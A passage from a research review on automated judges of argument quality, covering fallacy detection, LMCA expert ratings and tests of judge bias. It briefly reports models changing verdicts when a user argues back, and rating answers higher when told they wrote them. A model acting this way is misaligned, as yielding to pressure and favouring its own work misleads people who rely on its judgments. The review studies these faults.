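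To train and test the system, the researchers had a language model write 4,000 arguments in 20 schemes. Experts kept the 3,566 that followed the requested scheme, topic and side. Experts also answered 4,687 critical questions about some of these arguments.

| Step | Test | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify one of 20 schemes | textbook-like arguments | 0.99 |
| Identify one of 20 schemes | real broadcast debates | 0.01 |
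| Identify one of 8 groups of schemes, after extra training on debates | real broadcast debates | 0.45 |
| Answer the questions, trained RoBERTa | textbook-like arguments | 0.71 |
| The same, with evidence that the experts had collected | textbook-like arguments | 0.74 |
| Answer the questions, GPT-4 | textbook-like arguments | 0.64 |

The system almost completely failed to identify schemes in real speech. In the written examples, an argument about wasted effort states that stopping now would waste what somebody has already done, but a speaker in a debate said only that "we embed the successes that we have had" and that there was still work to do. Because the questions depend on the scheme, choosing the wrong scheme produces the wrong questions, and better answers to them wouldn't help.

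GPT-4 also tended to accept arguments too easily, answering yes to 53% of the questions that experts had answered with no. This weakness is different from flagging good arguments, and is related to the finding in *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) that models vary in how well they resist fallacies in a debate. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence scored the two steps separately, so their results can't show how often the whole system would flag a good argument.

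Some critical questions have no agreed answer. One argument in the study is that gun owners should need training and a background check because drivers need a licence. The critical question is whether cars and guns differ in a way that undermines the comparison. In their example, the researchers answer yes and treat the argument as potential misinformation. But supporters and opponents of gun control disagree about this, so answering yes would present one side's view as a logical error. The experts' agreement on such questions was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42.

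A program could instead ask the questions and leave the answers to the reader. This avoids wrong verdicts, but the questions might be useless. According to *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), Blanca Calvo Figueras and Rodrigo Agerri had earlier found that language models often wrote questions that were too general, brought in ideas that weren't in the text, or only tested reading comprehension.

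### Checklists, patterns and added training data

In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the instructions by turning the definitions of 232 fallacies into lists of yes/no checks. They gave models one example of each fallacy and asked them to name the fallacy. In another version, the model also had to look up easily confused fallacies in a graph and check those before answering.

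| Correct names (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 42.2 | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| Yes/no checks | 55.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| Yes/no checks and graph | 62.9 | 47.8 | 52.2 |

The checks alone made two of the three models worse. Wang and colleagues think these models followed the steps less faithfully and stuck with their first guess. Adding the graph helped all three, but the gain may be inflated because the researchers built the graph from mistakes models had made on the same 232 examples, so it contained hints about where they would go wrong. On new examples, the models might confuse other fallacies.

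Papadopulos and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their training and test examples separate. They had language models extract recurring patterns from LOGIC's training examples, such as "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven", and added them to the instructions. GPT-4o's accuracy at naming fallacies in the test examples rose from 62.7% to 73.2%, and o4-mini's from 61.7% to 72.2%.

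More training examples can also help. In *MisSynth* (2025), a language model writes artificial fallacies based on retrieved text, and a smaller model then trains on them. This raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B by more than 35 points on a test of fallacies in misrepresented science. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz found in *The Facts Speak for Themselves* (2025) that small trained models generally name fallacies better than large language models do, even in textbook examples. This advantage doesn't always carry over to new text. In tests by Yeh and colleagues, a small model trained on CoCoLoFa named the fallacies in that dataset slightly better than GPT-4o did (0.87 to 0.85), but GPT-4o did much better on the Reddit corpus (0.81 to 0.61).

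All of these gains are in naming fallacies. None of them shows that a program has become less likely to flag a good argument like Lind's, and better pattern recognition could even make that mistake more common.

Counterfactual training data addresses the mistake directly by pairing a fallacious argument with a version changed just enough to repair it, for example by replacing Hall with Lind. Both versions share the same scheme, so a classifier trained on them can no longer succeed by recognizing it. Navyansh Singh tried such examples in an earlier 2026 study and, as Singh and colleagues summarize it, found the bias "real and persistent". Scheme Foils could also serve as training data, but its creators used it only for testing. It is still unknown whether training on a balanced set of good and bad uses of each scheme would lower the false-positive rate, but this would be fairly easy to test.

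### Do the labels fit real arguments?

A more basic objection is that many textbook fallacies, like the personal attack in the Danish debate, can be reasonable arguments. If so, some of a detector's errors come from its list of fallacies, and better training on the same labels won't fix those errors.

Whether a slippery slope argument is fallacious depends on how likely its steps are. A councillor might argue against letting one café put tables on the pavement, because the other cafés will demand the same, the council will have to agree, and wheelchair users will no longer be able to get past. If each of these three steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the feared result has a 73% chance, and the councillor has a good argument. If each has a 50% chance, the result has a 12.5% chance. The wording can be identical in both cases, so a detector can't determine from the text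 alone how the other cafés and the council would behave.

Datasets also differ in how they define fallacies. Yeh and colleagues point out that some define an appeal to authority as citing a false authority, while others include citing a real authority without further evidence. Only Hall's argument is a fallacy under the first definition, but Lind's is too under the second, since the sentence offers nothing beyond her word. If a detector trained on the second definition flagged Lind's argument, it would be applying its labels correctly. The fault would lie with the definition, under which most of what people know from experts rests on a fallacy.

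Experts disagree about particular comments even when they share a list of fallacies. One CoCoLoFa comment on abortion said that the majority's voice should guide lawmakers, because "That's what democracy is about." One linguist labelled it a fallacy, while the other saw the same pattern but considered it a legitimate point about what democracy means. The comment would be a poor argument about whether abortion is morally right but a better one about who should decide the law, and it's unclear which question the commenter meant.

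Hasty generalization is the hardest fallacy to label. The linguists' kappa for it was 0.21 on CoCoLoFa and −0.03 on the Reddit corpus, the latter no better than chance. Low agreement is to be expected because a sample can be too small by a little or by a lot. Two broken Hondas are weak evidence about the brand, two hundred would be much better, and no particular number turns the fallacy into a good argument. Annotators who must answer yes or no have to choose a cutoff, and they choose different ones.

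The linguists agreed fairly well on other categories, appeals to worse problems and slippery slopes (0.68), which suggests that trained readers can recognize these fallacies. A label can also direct attention to a specific weakness more quickly than a general rating can. But the agreement is weaker support for the labels than it looks, because workers had written the CoCoLoFa comments to fit the definitions. Two people can also agree that a comment contains a slippery slope without having checked whether the first step would lead to the predicted outcome.

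The objection is strongest against a detector that only labels patterns. It is weaker against critical questions, because their answers can depend on the context. In the café tables example, a program could ask whether the council has refused similar requests before. If the council has, the second step of the councillor's argument is weak. If it has always granted them, the argument deserves to be taken seriously, even if a textbook would call it a fallacy.

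## Rating the strength of informal arguments

A council weighing the case for a 20 mph limit on Station Road against the reply that drivers would cut past a primary school would want to know which argument is stronger. Both are reasonable, but a validity checker rejects the case for the limit just as it rejects a baseless argument, and a fallacy detector can only flag an argument or pass it. To compare the two, a machine judge has to rate the degree of each argument's strength.

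### Ways to ask for a rating

The simplest method is to ask a language model for one overall score, say from 0 to 1. This takes little compute, but the score is hard to interpret. A 0.5 for the 20 mph argument could mean that the model rates the premise about deaths as doubtful, or that it rates the premise as true but insufficient to support the conclusion. Models also use scales differently, so one model's 0.7 may be equivalent to another's 0.4.

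A rubric splits the judgment into several questions and defines what each score means. When a person and a machine disagree, the separate scores help show which questions they disagree on. But whoever writes the rubric decides what counts as a good argument, and a judge that follows it perfectly applies that person's standard.

Pairwise comparison, which crowd workers used for Webis-ArgQuality-20, avoids the problem of scales, but the better of two arguments may still be bad.

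Researchers can also compute a score from a model's probabilities instead of using its written answer. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* asks a model for a digit from 0 to 9 and averages the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, the score is 7. The same argument then gets the same score every time, while written answers can vary from run to run.

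### Twelve models compared with crowd workers

Ocampo and colleagues tested pairwise comparison with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models judged the 13,952 pairs of arguments in Webis-ArgQuality-20 that crowd workers had already compared. For each pair, the researchers asked which argument was logically stronger, and separately which was rhetorically and dialectically stronger. The models could reply only "A", "B" or "Tie". Each model judged every pair three times, and the researchers used the majority labels to rank the arguments with a Bradley–Terry model.

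The table shows results for four of the models and two trivial judges, averaged over the three qualities. "With examples" means the instructions included three pairs on the same topic, along with the crowd's answers.

| Judge | Reported kappa | Same label as the crowd worker | Rank correlation with the crowd's scores | Same label in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, with examples | 0.49 | 52.9% | 0.48 | 100% |
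| Qwen2.5-72B, no examples | 0.47 | 50.8% | 0.47 | 91% |
| Olmo2-7B, with examples | 0.40 | 44.5% | −0.10 | 100% |
| Mistral-22B, with examples | 0.38 | 42.7% | −0.05 | 35% |
| Always answering "A" | 0.43 | 46.9% | 0.12 | not applicable |
| Answering at random | 0.29 | 35.8% | −0.01 | not applicable |

Llama-70B had the highest kappa, 0.493. But these kappas can't have their usual meaning, because a judge that always answers "A" or answers at random should get about 0. The crowd workers chose "A" for about 47% of pairs, "B" for about 40% and "Tie" for the rest. If Llama-70B used the labels in the same proportions, it would agree with the workers on about 40% of pairs by chance. Its actual agreement of 53% would then give an ordinary kappa of (0.53 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.22.

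The correlations are better evidence, since both trivial judges score close to zero on them. Llama-70B's ranking correlated with the crowd's at 0.477 (Spearman), 0.473 (Pearson) and 0.327 (Kendall). The Kendall value means the model put about two-thirds of all pairs of arguments in the same order as the crowd, compared with half for random guessing.

Ranking arguments by length would have matched the crowd's scores more closely than any of the 12 models did, since text length correlates with those scores at up to 0.65. The models may still be better judges of quality than a word counter, because the crowd may have rewarded padding, but a correlation of 0.47 doesn't justify replacing the crowd with a model.

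The rankings from Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B correlated with each other at 0.82, much more strongly than with human judgments. Both models may have detected qualities that hurried crowd workers missed, or similar training texts may have given them the same tendencies.

Ocampo and colleagues also told the models to consider the parts of each quality, such as relevance and sufficiency, before answering. These chain-of-thought instructions didn't reliably help. But the models had nowhere to write their reasoning, as in the syllogism test with one-word replies, so the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning improves such judgments.

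### Why repeating the question isn't enough

Ocampo and colleagues describe the models as stable, with different labels in at most 7.75% of cases, but that figure counts only the pairs that received all three possible labels in three runs. It comes from the least stable model, Mistral-22B with examples, which gave the same label in all three runs on 35% of pairs. Most of the other models were far more consistent.

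Olmo2-7B gave the same label each time it was asked the same question, but its ranking had almost no relationship to the crowd's. It chose "B" too often, whatever the arguments were. Repeating a question can expose random errors, but it won't reveal that a model misunderstands an argument in the same way each time, and a majority vote over the model's answers won't correct the error.

The perfect scores for stability are also suspicious. The researchers set the models to pick their answers partly at random, so one would expect at least a few changes among 13,952 pairs. Perhaps the three runs used the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. In that case, the second and third runs would only have repeated the first.

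The study did not include the strongest models. Its Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, and none of the 12 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Ocampo and colleagues wanted models that others could rerun, and they acknowledge that newer ones may do better.

### LMCA and its seven ratings

Experts who spend several minutes on each argument set a more demanding standard than crowd workers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used such experts to build a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). Each item pairs a position text with an argument against it, called a critique. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCA contains 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. The positions come from sources such as books, blogs and student coursework, and their subjects include decision theory,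 ethics, politics and AI risk.

Nobody can look up the right answer to most of these questions. Cooper and colleagues assume that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on how strong an argument is. For example, philosophers haven't settled whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but both sides can see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is almost irrelevant if the utilitarian has limited the theory to finite cases.

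One position in LMCA tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". Another objects to the premise that all her beliefs are true, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts rated both critiques from 0 to 1 on LMCA's seven dimensions, and Claude Opus 4 rated the critique about her belief:

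| Dimension | What it measures | "Her belief contains an ought", experts | The same, Claude Opus 4 | "All her beliefs are true" is a moral claim, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | how much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims | 0–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | how much of the critique is true | 0–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
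| Clarity | whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight | how much of it contributes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | whether it sticks to one objection | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | how good it is, all things considered | 0–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

The experts are right about the critique of Aunt Dahlia's belief. The premise "Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry" describes what she believes, and it could be true whatever Bertie ought to do. Claude Opus 4 correctly classified the premise as a description of a belief but still accepted the objection. This error made three of its seven scores wrong, so a rubric doesn't prevent bad scores when a judge has misread the argument. Cooper and colleagues found that giving models a few rated examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes of this kind.

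"Strength" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere because it covers only the claims that a critique attacks. Multiplying it by centrality gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes. Suppose a position says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that disproves X lowers the chance of Z to 50%, a drop of one third, so its centrality is about 1/3. A critique that only makes X half as likely has the same centrality but a strength of 0.5, so the product is about 0.17.

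Raters often disagree about a critique's centrality and strength but give similar products of the two. One critique is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still rewards tactical votes. One expert rated its strength 0.94 and another 0.55, but their products were 0.32 and 0.28. Cooper and colleagues therefore ignore disagreements about centrality or strength alone.

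### How the experts handled disagreement

To find out how much experts agree, four researchers independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters came to agree closely on one critique despite opposite views about its conclusion, which supports the idea behind LMCA. Three disagreements remained large. One was over a critique of a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing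 this would already have taken the objection into account.

The same question arises with everyday arguments. "A 20 mph limit will make journeys slower" is true, but supporters of the limit already know it. Whether the remark weakens their case depends on what we assume they have considered.

### How well models match the experts

A fair measure is hard to choose, because a model can lower its mean squared error by giving less extreme ratings, without judging any better. Suppose all the expert ratings were 0 or 1 and a model was right 80% of the time. Its mean squared error would be 0.20 if it answered 0 and 1, but 0.16 if it answered 0.2 and 0.8. By mean squared error, only a few leading models in 2025 beat a program that gave every critique the dataset's average score.

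Cooper and colleagues therefore compared models on how they ordered critiques of the same position. If a model reverses two critiques, its error is the difference between the expert's ratings of them. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.3 gives an error of 0.6, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. Random answers had an average error of 0.173. Since guessing orders half of the pairs wrong, ordering every pair wrong would give an average error of about 0.346. Dividing a model's average error by 0.346 gives the share of pairs it ordered wrong, weighted by the difference in their ratings.

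| Model, September 2025 | Ranking error | Weighted share of pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.103 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | 46% |
| Random answers | 0.173 | 50% |

Neighbouring models in this table may not really differ, because the margins of error are around 0.02. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is much too large to be due to chance.

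GPT-5 still matched the ratings of Emery Cooper, the main rater, less closely than a second expert did. On 209 critiques, GPT-5's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.208 on average, while those of the researcher Caspar Oesterheld differed by 0.139. Cooper and colleagues gave half the weight in these averages to the gap in overall scores and a fifth to the gap in the product of centrality and strength. Two other researchers also came closer to Cooper's ratings than GPT-5 did.

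Letting models reason at length before answering helped little. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Extended reasoning may have helped less here than on syllogisms because the instructions asked every model to think step by step, so even the versions without extended reasoning wrote out some reasoning. Cooper and colleagues suggest that companies train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over well.

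In a more recent small test, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a ranking error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 with written reasoning and 0.065 without it. The smaller Qwen 3.6-27B had an error of 0.100 with written reasoning. The test used different critiques, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

The researchers then trained the Qwen model on a few hundred expert ratings, which closed about half the gap to Opus on critiques it hadn't seen. Most of this improvement came from no longer over-rating weak critiques. In one follow-up with longer training, the model's error fell from 0.111 to 0.053. The researchers conclude that models can judge such arguments better than they normally do. But the model may instead have learned one expert's standards, which would also lower its error. Testing it against the ratings of researchers who had no part in LMCA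 would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The LMCA score and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

According to Epoch AI, the current LMCA score is 100 times the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. Like any correlation, it doesn't penalize a model that is consistently too generous.

The creators estimate that noise in the ratings would limit even a perfect judge to a score of about 85. If this ceiling is the square root of the ratings' reliability, as in the earlier calculation, the reliability is about 0.72. A single expert rating of the debate texts had a reliability of 0.44.

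The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA (60%) with two other tests. ACCoRD (20%) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. DTBench (20%) has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which, for example, someone can predict what the model will do. A perfect judge could score about 100 on ACCoRD and DTBench but only about 85 on LMCA, so the ceiling for the index is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91.

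In August 2026 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with an index score of 73.6, give or take 2.1. ACCoRD and DTBench can contribute at most 40 points to the index, so LMCA must have contributed at least 33.6 of its possible 60, which implies an LMCA score of at least 56. Cooper and colleagues write that even the best LMCA score is well below 85, so Opus 5's correlation with the experts is between 0.56 and 0.85.

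Index scores have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. Some of this progress comes from DTBench, which doesn't test the rating of arguments and on which Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of questions correctly. For LMCA alone, Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the best models to start approaching the ceiling around August 2027. They ran every model at its highest effort setting, so the same models may do worse in everyday use.

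### One main rater and a few subjects

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. At most 679, fewer than half, have a rating from anyone else. The other raters are mostly Cooper's colleagues, who share a field and spent hours discussing their standards. Their agreement shows that a small group can apply the rubric consistently, but, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, different raters could have produced different results.

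A model may also get a good score for the wrong reason. In the 2025 version, language models wrote about half of the critiques, and these tended to be weak. Long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong, so a judge that merely recognized the researchers' style would do fairly well. The trained Qwen model kept its advantage when the critiques were reworded, which makes it less likely that it simply relied on wording.

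The rubric limits what LMCA can show about everyday arguments. It gives no credit for appeals to authority, so a critique saying that most philosophers reject a view gets a strength of 0. This makes sense in philosophy, where readers can weigh the reasons themselves, but less sense on climate questions, where most people have to rely on experts such as Anna Lind. A model could learn to match LMCA's ratings perfectly and still give no credit to any argument like Lind's.

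Competitive debating would be a useful test in another field, because experienced judges score speeches on many topics and have to weigh evidence as well as logic. DebateBench, a 2025 dataset, contains transcribed debates with the judges' ratings of each speech. Cooper and colleagues adapted 18 of its texts as positions for LMCA, but they rated critiques of those texts and did not test whether models agree with the debate judges. High agreement on LMCA therefore does not guarantee that a model could score a debate.

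### Why agreement with crowds and experts differs

The best model in the pairwise study correlated with crowd workers at about 0.47, while Opus 5 correlates with LMCA's experts at 0.56 or more. Noise in the workers' choices could explain part of this gap, since only one worker judged each pair on each quality. It can't explain all of Llama-70B's shortfall, because text length alone correlates with those choices at 0.65, so the noise still allows a correlation at least that high.

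The models probably matter more. A version of Mistral Small released after the one in the pairwise study had a ranking error of 0.165 on LMCA, barely better than guessing, and GPT-4o wasn't much better at 0.146. If the 12 older models had been tested on LMCA, most of them would probably have done badly there too. Age isn't decisive, though, since an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an error of 0.103.

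The tasks also differ in ways that favour agreement on LMCA. A critique has a definite target and often either refutes it or fails completely, and this wide range of quality makes high correlations easier to reach than they would be among middling arguments. The crowd workers compared free-standing texts from debate websites, where it's less clear what an argument has to achieve. They also chose the text with "the better logical structure", which a weak argument can have, whereas the models chose the one that was "logically stronger".

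Researchers could separate these explanations by asking current models exactly the same questions about the same pairs that the crowd workers judged, and by asking crowd workers to rate the LMCA critiques. If Opus 5 predicted the crowd's judgments no better than Llama-70B, model weakness would no longer be a good explanation. Researchers could then check whether the workers were favoring longer arguments.

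## Testing a machine judge for bias and inconsistency

Comparing a judge with human ratings can miss faults that the raters share, such as a preference for long arguments. A user can find many such faults without ratings by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict and checking whether the verdict changes.

Suppose a judge compares the two arguments about Station Road. One is that a 20 mph limit would save pedestrians' lives, and the other is that drivers would cut past a primary school. The judge picks the first.

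### Swapping the order

The easiest test is to show the judge the same two arguments in the opposite order. If it picks whichever came first both times, the user can't tell from its choices which argument is better.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 set-ups of language models, which decided difficult appeal cases after reading an argument for each side. Reversing the order of the arguments changed 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 58% of those from GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. Three set-ups significantly favoured the side presented first and five the side presented second. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning showed no significant preference, choosing the first side 51% of the time. Counting only how often it chose the first side would therefore not reveal how often its verdicts changed with the order.

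The same model can favour the first option in one task and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 273 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for only 27. No fixed correction would suit both tasks, so users have to test for position bias on their own material.

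*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging every pair in both orders, accepting the verdict if it stays the same and recording a tie if it changes. This doubles the number of judgments. It also can't guarantee a good verdict, since a judge that chose at random would pick the same winner in both orders half the time.

### Paraphrasing

Next, the user rewrites an argument without changing its content. If the rating moves much, the judge is responding to the wording.

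The Qwen model in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* passed this test even before the researchers trained it on expert ratings. Its ratings of rewritten critiques were almost the same as its ratings of the originals. But it was still a poor judge of weak arguments. The researchers looked at critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Very weak critiques | Number | Untrained model's mean score | Untrained model scored 0.9 or more | Trained model scored 0.9 or more |
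|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

One explanation is that the untrained model scored fluent, confident writing as if it were good reasoning. Another is that the dataset's creators had used judge models to filter the machine-written critiques, so the bad ones that remained were partly those that such judges overrate. The researchers call this selection fairly weak and note that nobody chose critiques to fool Qwen in particular. Still, the gap between 29% and 10% can't be attributed entirely to a preference for machine-written text.

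The training used a bell curve over the digits 0 to 9, centred on the expert's rating. Without the curve, a model could have matched a rating of 5 by splitting its probability between 1 and 9. The trained model kept its advantage on rewritten critiques, but on Mandarin translations it did worse than the untrained model in two of five divisions of the data. When the researchers trained the model for longer on one division, its error on translations fell from 0.084 to 0.055.

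A judge could still pass the paraphrase test by relying on something that rewriting preserves, such as a confident tone.

### Changing the length

To test for length bias, the user pads an argument with repetitive or irrelevant sentences. The rating should stay the same or fall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that judges systematically prefer longer answers and suggests telling them to penalize unnecessary length.

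The legal study gives a reason to test a judge before telling it to penalize length. Suttle and Lillis counted the separate points in each argument and checked whether the side with more points won. The count had a significant effect in eight of the 20 set-ups, but the direction varied. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the side with more points, which won up to 59% of the time. Both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups favoured the side with fewer, as did GPT-5.1 with low reasoning. If the judges that favoured fewer points also mark down long texts, telling them to penalize length could make them worse.

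The number of points is only a rough measure of length, and an extra point may improve the argument. Padding the same argument avoids both problems.

### Changing the stated author

One way to test a machine judge for bias is to change who makes an argument and compare the ratings. The case for a 20 mph speed limit should get the same rating whether a road-safety charity or a drivers' club makes it, because it relies on facts about collisions. If an argument depends on who is speaking, however, replacing the climatologist Anna Lind with the talk-show host Max Hall should lower the rating.

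Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a large test with political sources. GPT-6 Sol rated two arguments about US policy on AI, each under two names:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its ratings. Loi thinks the model marked down an argument that the group would be unlikely to make. Some of the models' written evaluations support this, but the experiment didn't rule out other explanations, such as how credible each group is on each subject. With GPT-4o, the effect was below the study's threshold of 0.05 for every pair.

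In an earlier trial, Loi found that an unlikely source could also raise an argument's rating. Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for reforming Germany's limit on public borrowing at 0.65, but at 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for defending strict budgets. An argument for keeping the limit fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, another unlikely source because her party usually wants more public spending. These results are only suggestive because the ratings came from single conversations, in which earlier answers could influence later ones. Loi accepts that speaking against one's own side can be evidence of sincerity, but argues that a judge should keep this separate from the strength of the reasoning.

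Labels identifying a text's author as a person or a machine seem to affect models' ratings less than people's. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed comments from CoCoLoFa to 505 people and three language models under different labels. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the logic of fallacious comments at 2.40 with no label and 3.35 with the label "written by human". The ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed.

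The models' ratings were stable, but they separated fallacious comments from non-fallacious ones less sharply than people's ratings did. Without labels, people rated non-fallacious comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones. The gap was 1.2 for Gemini and 0.7 for each of the other two models.

A judge may also favour its own work. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) told models either that they had written an answer themselves or that another model had. Labelling an answer as the model's own raised its rating by an average of 0.105 points on a seven-point scale. In a related test, all 34 versions still corrected every wrong answer under either label. The study used answers to questions, so the effect on arguments could be larger or smaller.

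### Swapping the political side

Believable conclusions can distort judgments of whether a syllogism is valid, and conclusions that fit a judge's politics might distort its ratings of an argument's strength. To test for this, a user can write two versions of an argument that differ only in the political side they concern. For example, "The governor should resign because she hid a donation from an oil company" could be about a Republican in one version and a Democrat in the other. A judge fails if it consistently rates one version higher.

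The evidence on political slant is mixed and mostly indirect. Loi found that political sources had large effects, but found no general preference for the left or the right. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), judges compared answers about international conflicts in which two countries had traded places. Hiding the countries' names from the judges changed their scores only slightly.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026) also report a null result in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. In the original experiments, people who heard that the parties were deeply divided on an issue rated their own party's arguments as stronger. Ten models, most of them small or old, did not reproduce this pattern. The researchers mainly measured how closely the models resembled people, so the models may still have had other kinds of bias.

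*PoliticsBench* (2026) offers some evidence that judge models share a political lean. Three models scored texts for political alignment, with positive numbers for the left. On average, they gave a left-wing text 50, a right-wing text −62 and a supposedly balanced text 16. The models agreed closely, so adding more judges wouldn't have revealed the lean. But the balanced text may have leaned slightly left, and scoring a text's politics is a different task from rating its reasoning.

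A political lean in what models write is weak evidence about how they judge arguments. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, found that eight models gave more emphasis to economically left-wing and socially libertarian arguments. But *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that the left lean models show on questionnaires disappeared when they voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. The lean may not carry over to ratings of arguments either.

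### Repeating the run

Finally, the user submits exactly the same text again. Any difference between the verdicts shows how much of the judge's output is due to chance. A judge that repeats its verdict is consistent, but it may still be wrong.

Interpreting the other tests also requires repetition. Satla and Nagaraj gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with only the option labels changed. It got 39 right both times, but 11 of its answers changed, including five that went from right to wrong and five that went from wrong to right. Four answers also changed when the original questions were repeated exactly, so chance could explain some of the 11 changes but probably not all.

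The same comparison weakens part of the legal study. Without any arguments, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning gave its usual verdict on a case 93% of the time, so two runs would differ in up to 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 13% of cases. Reversing the order of the arguments changed 17% of its verdicts, so most of those changes may have been random. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning, two runs would differ in up to 6% of cases, but reversing the order changed 18% of verdicts, which points to a real effect of order. Repeating the runs with the arguments included would show how many of the changes were random.

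### How far an advocate can move a judge

Suttle and Lillis mainly wanted to know how much a verdict depends on the advocate's skill. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one human judge had dissented, so both answers were defensible. Four language models wrote arguments for each side. The researchers assigned the models to sides at random, so each would win half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference.

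The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A good judge should respond to better arguments, so this isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the machine judges did. The machine judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last.

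The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Each advocate appeared in 90 pairs, so its win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The graduates' verdicts are too noisy to show whether the machines favoured good legal reasoning or just good writing.

Resistance to a skilled advocate can also be misleading. In a further test, the researchers had each model decide a case from the facts alone, then showed it an argument for the other side, either in a new conversation or as the user's reply to its verdict.

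| Judge | Stronger advocate wins | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after an opposing argument, new conversation | The same, as a reply to its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

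GPT-5-nano was the hardest to sway by the first measure. The other columns suggest that this was because it couldn't tell the stronger argument from the weaker one, since it accepted most arguments it read alone.

### Agreeing with the user

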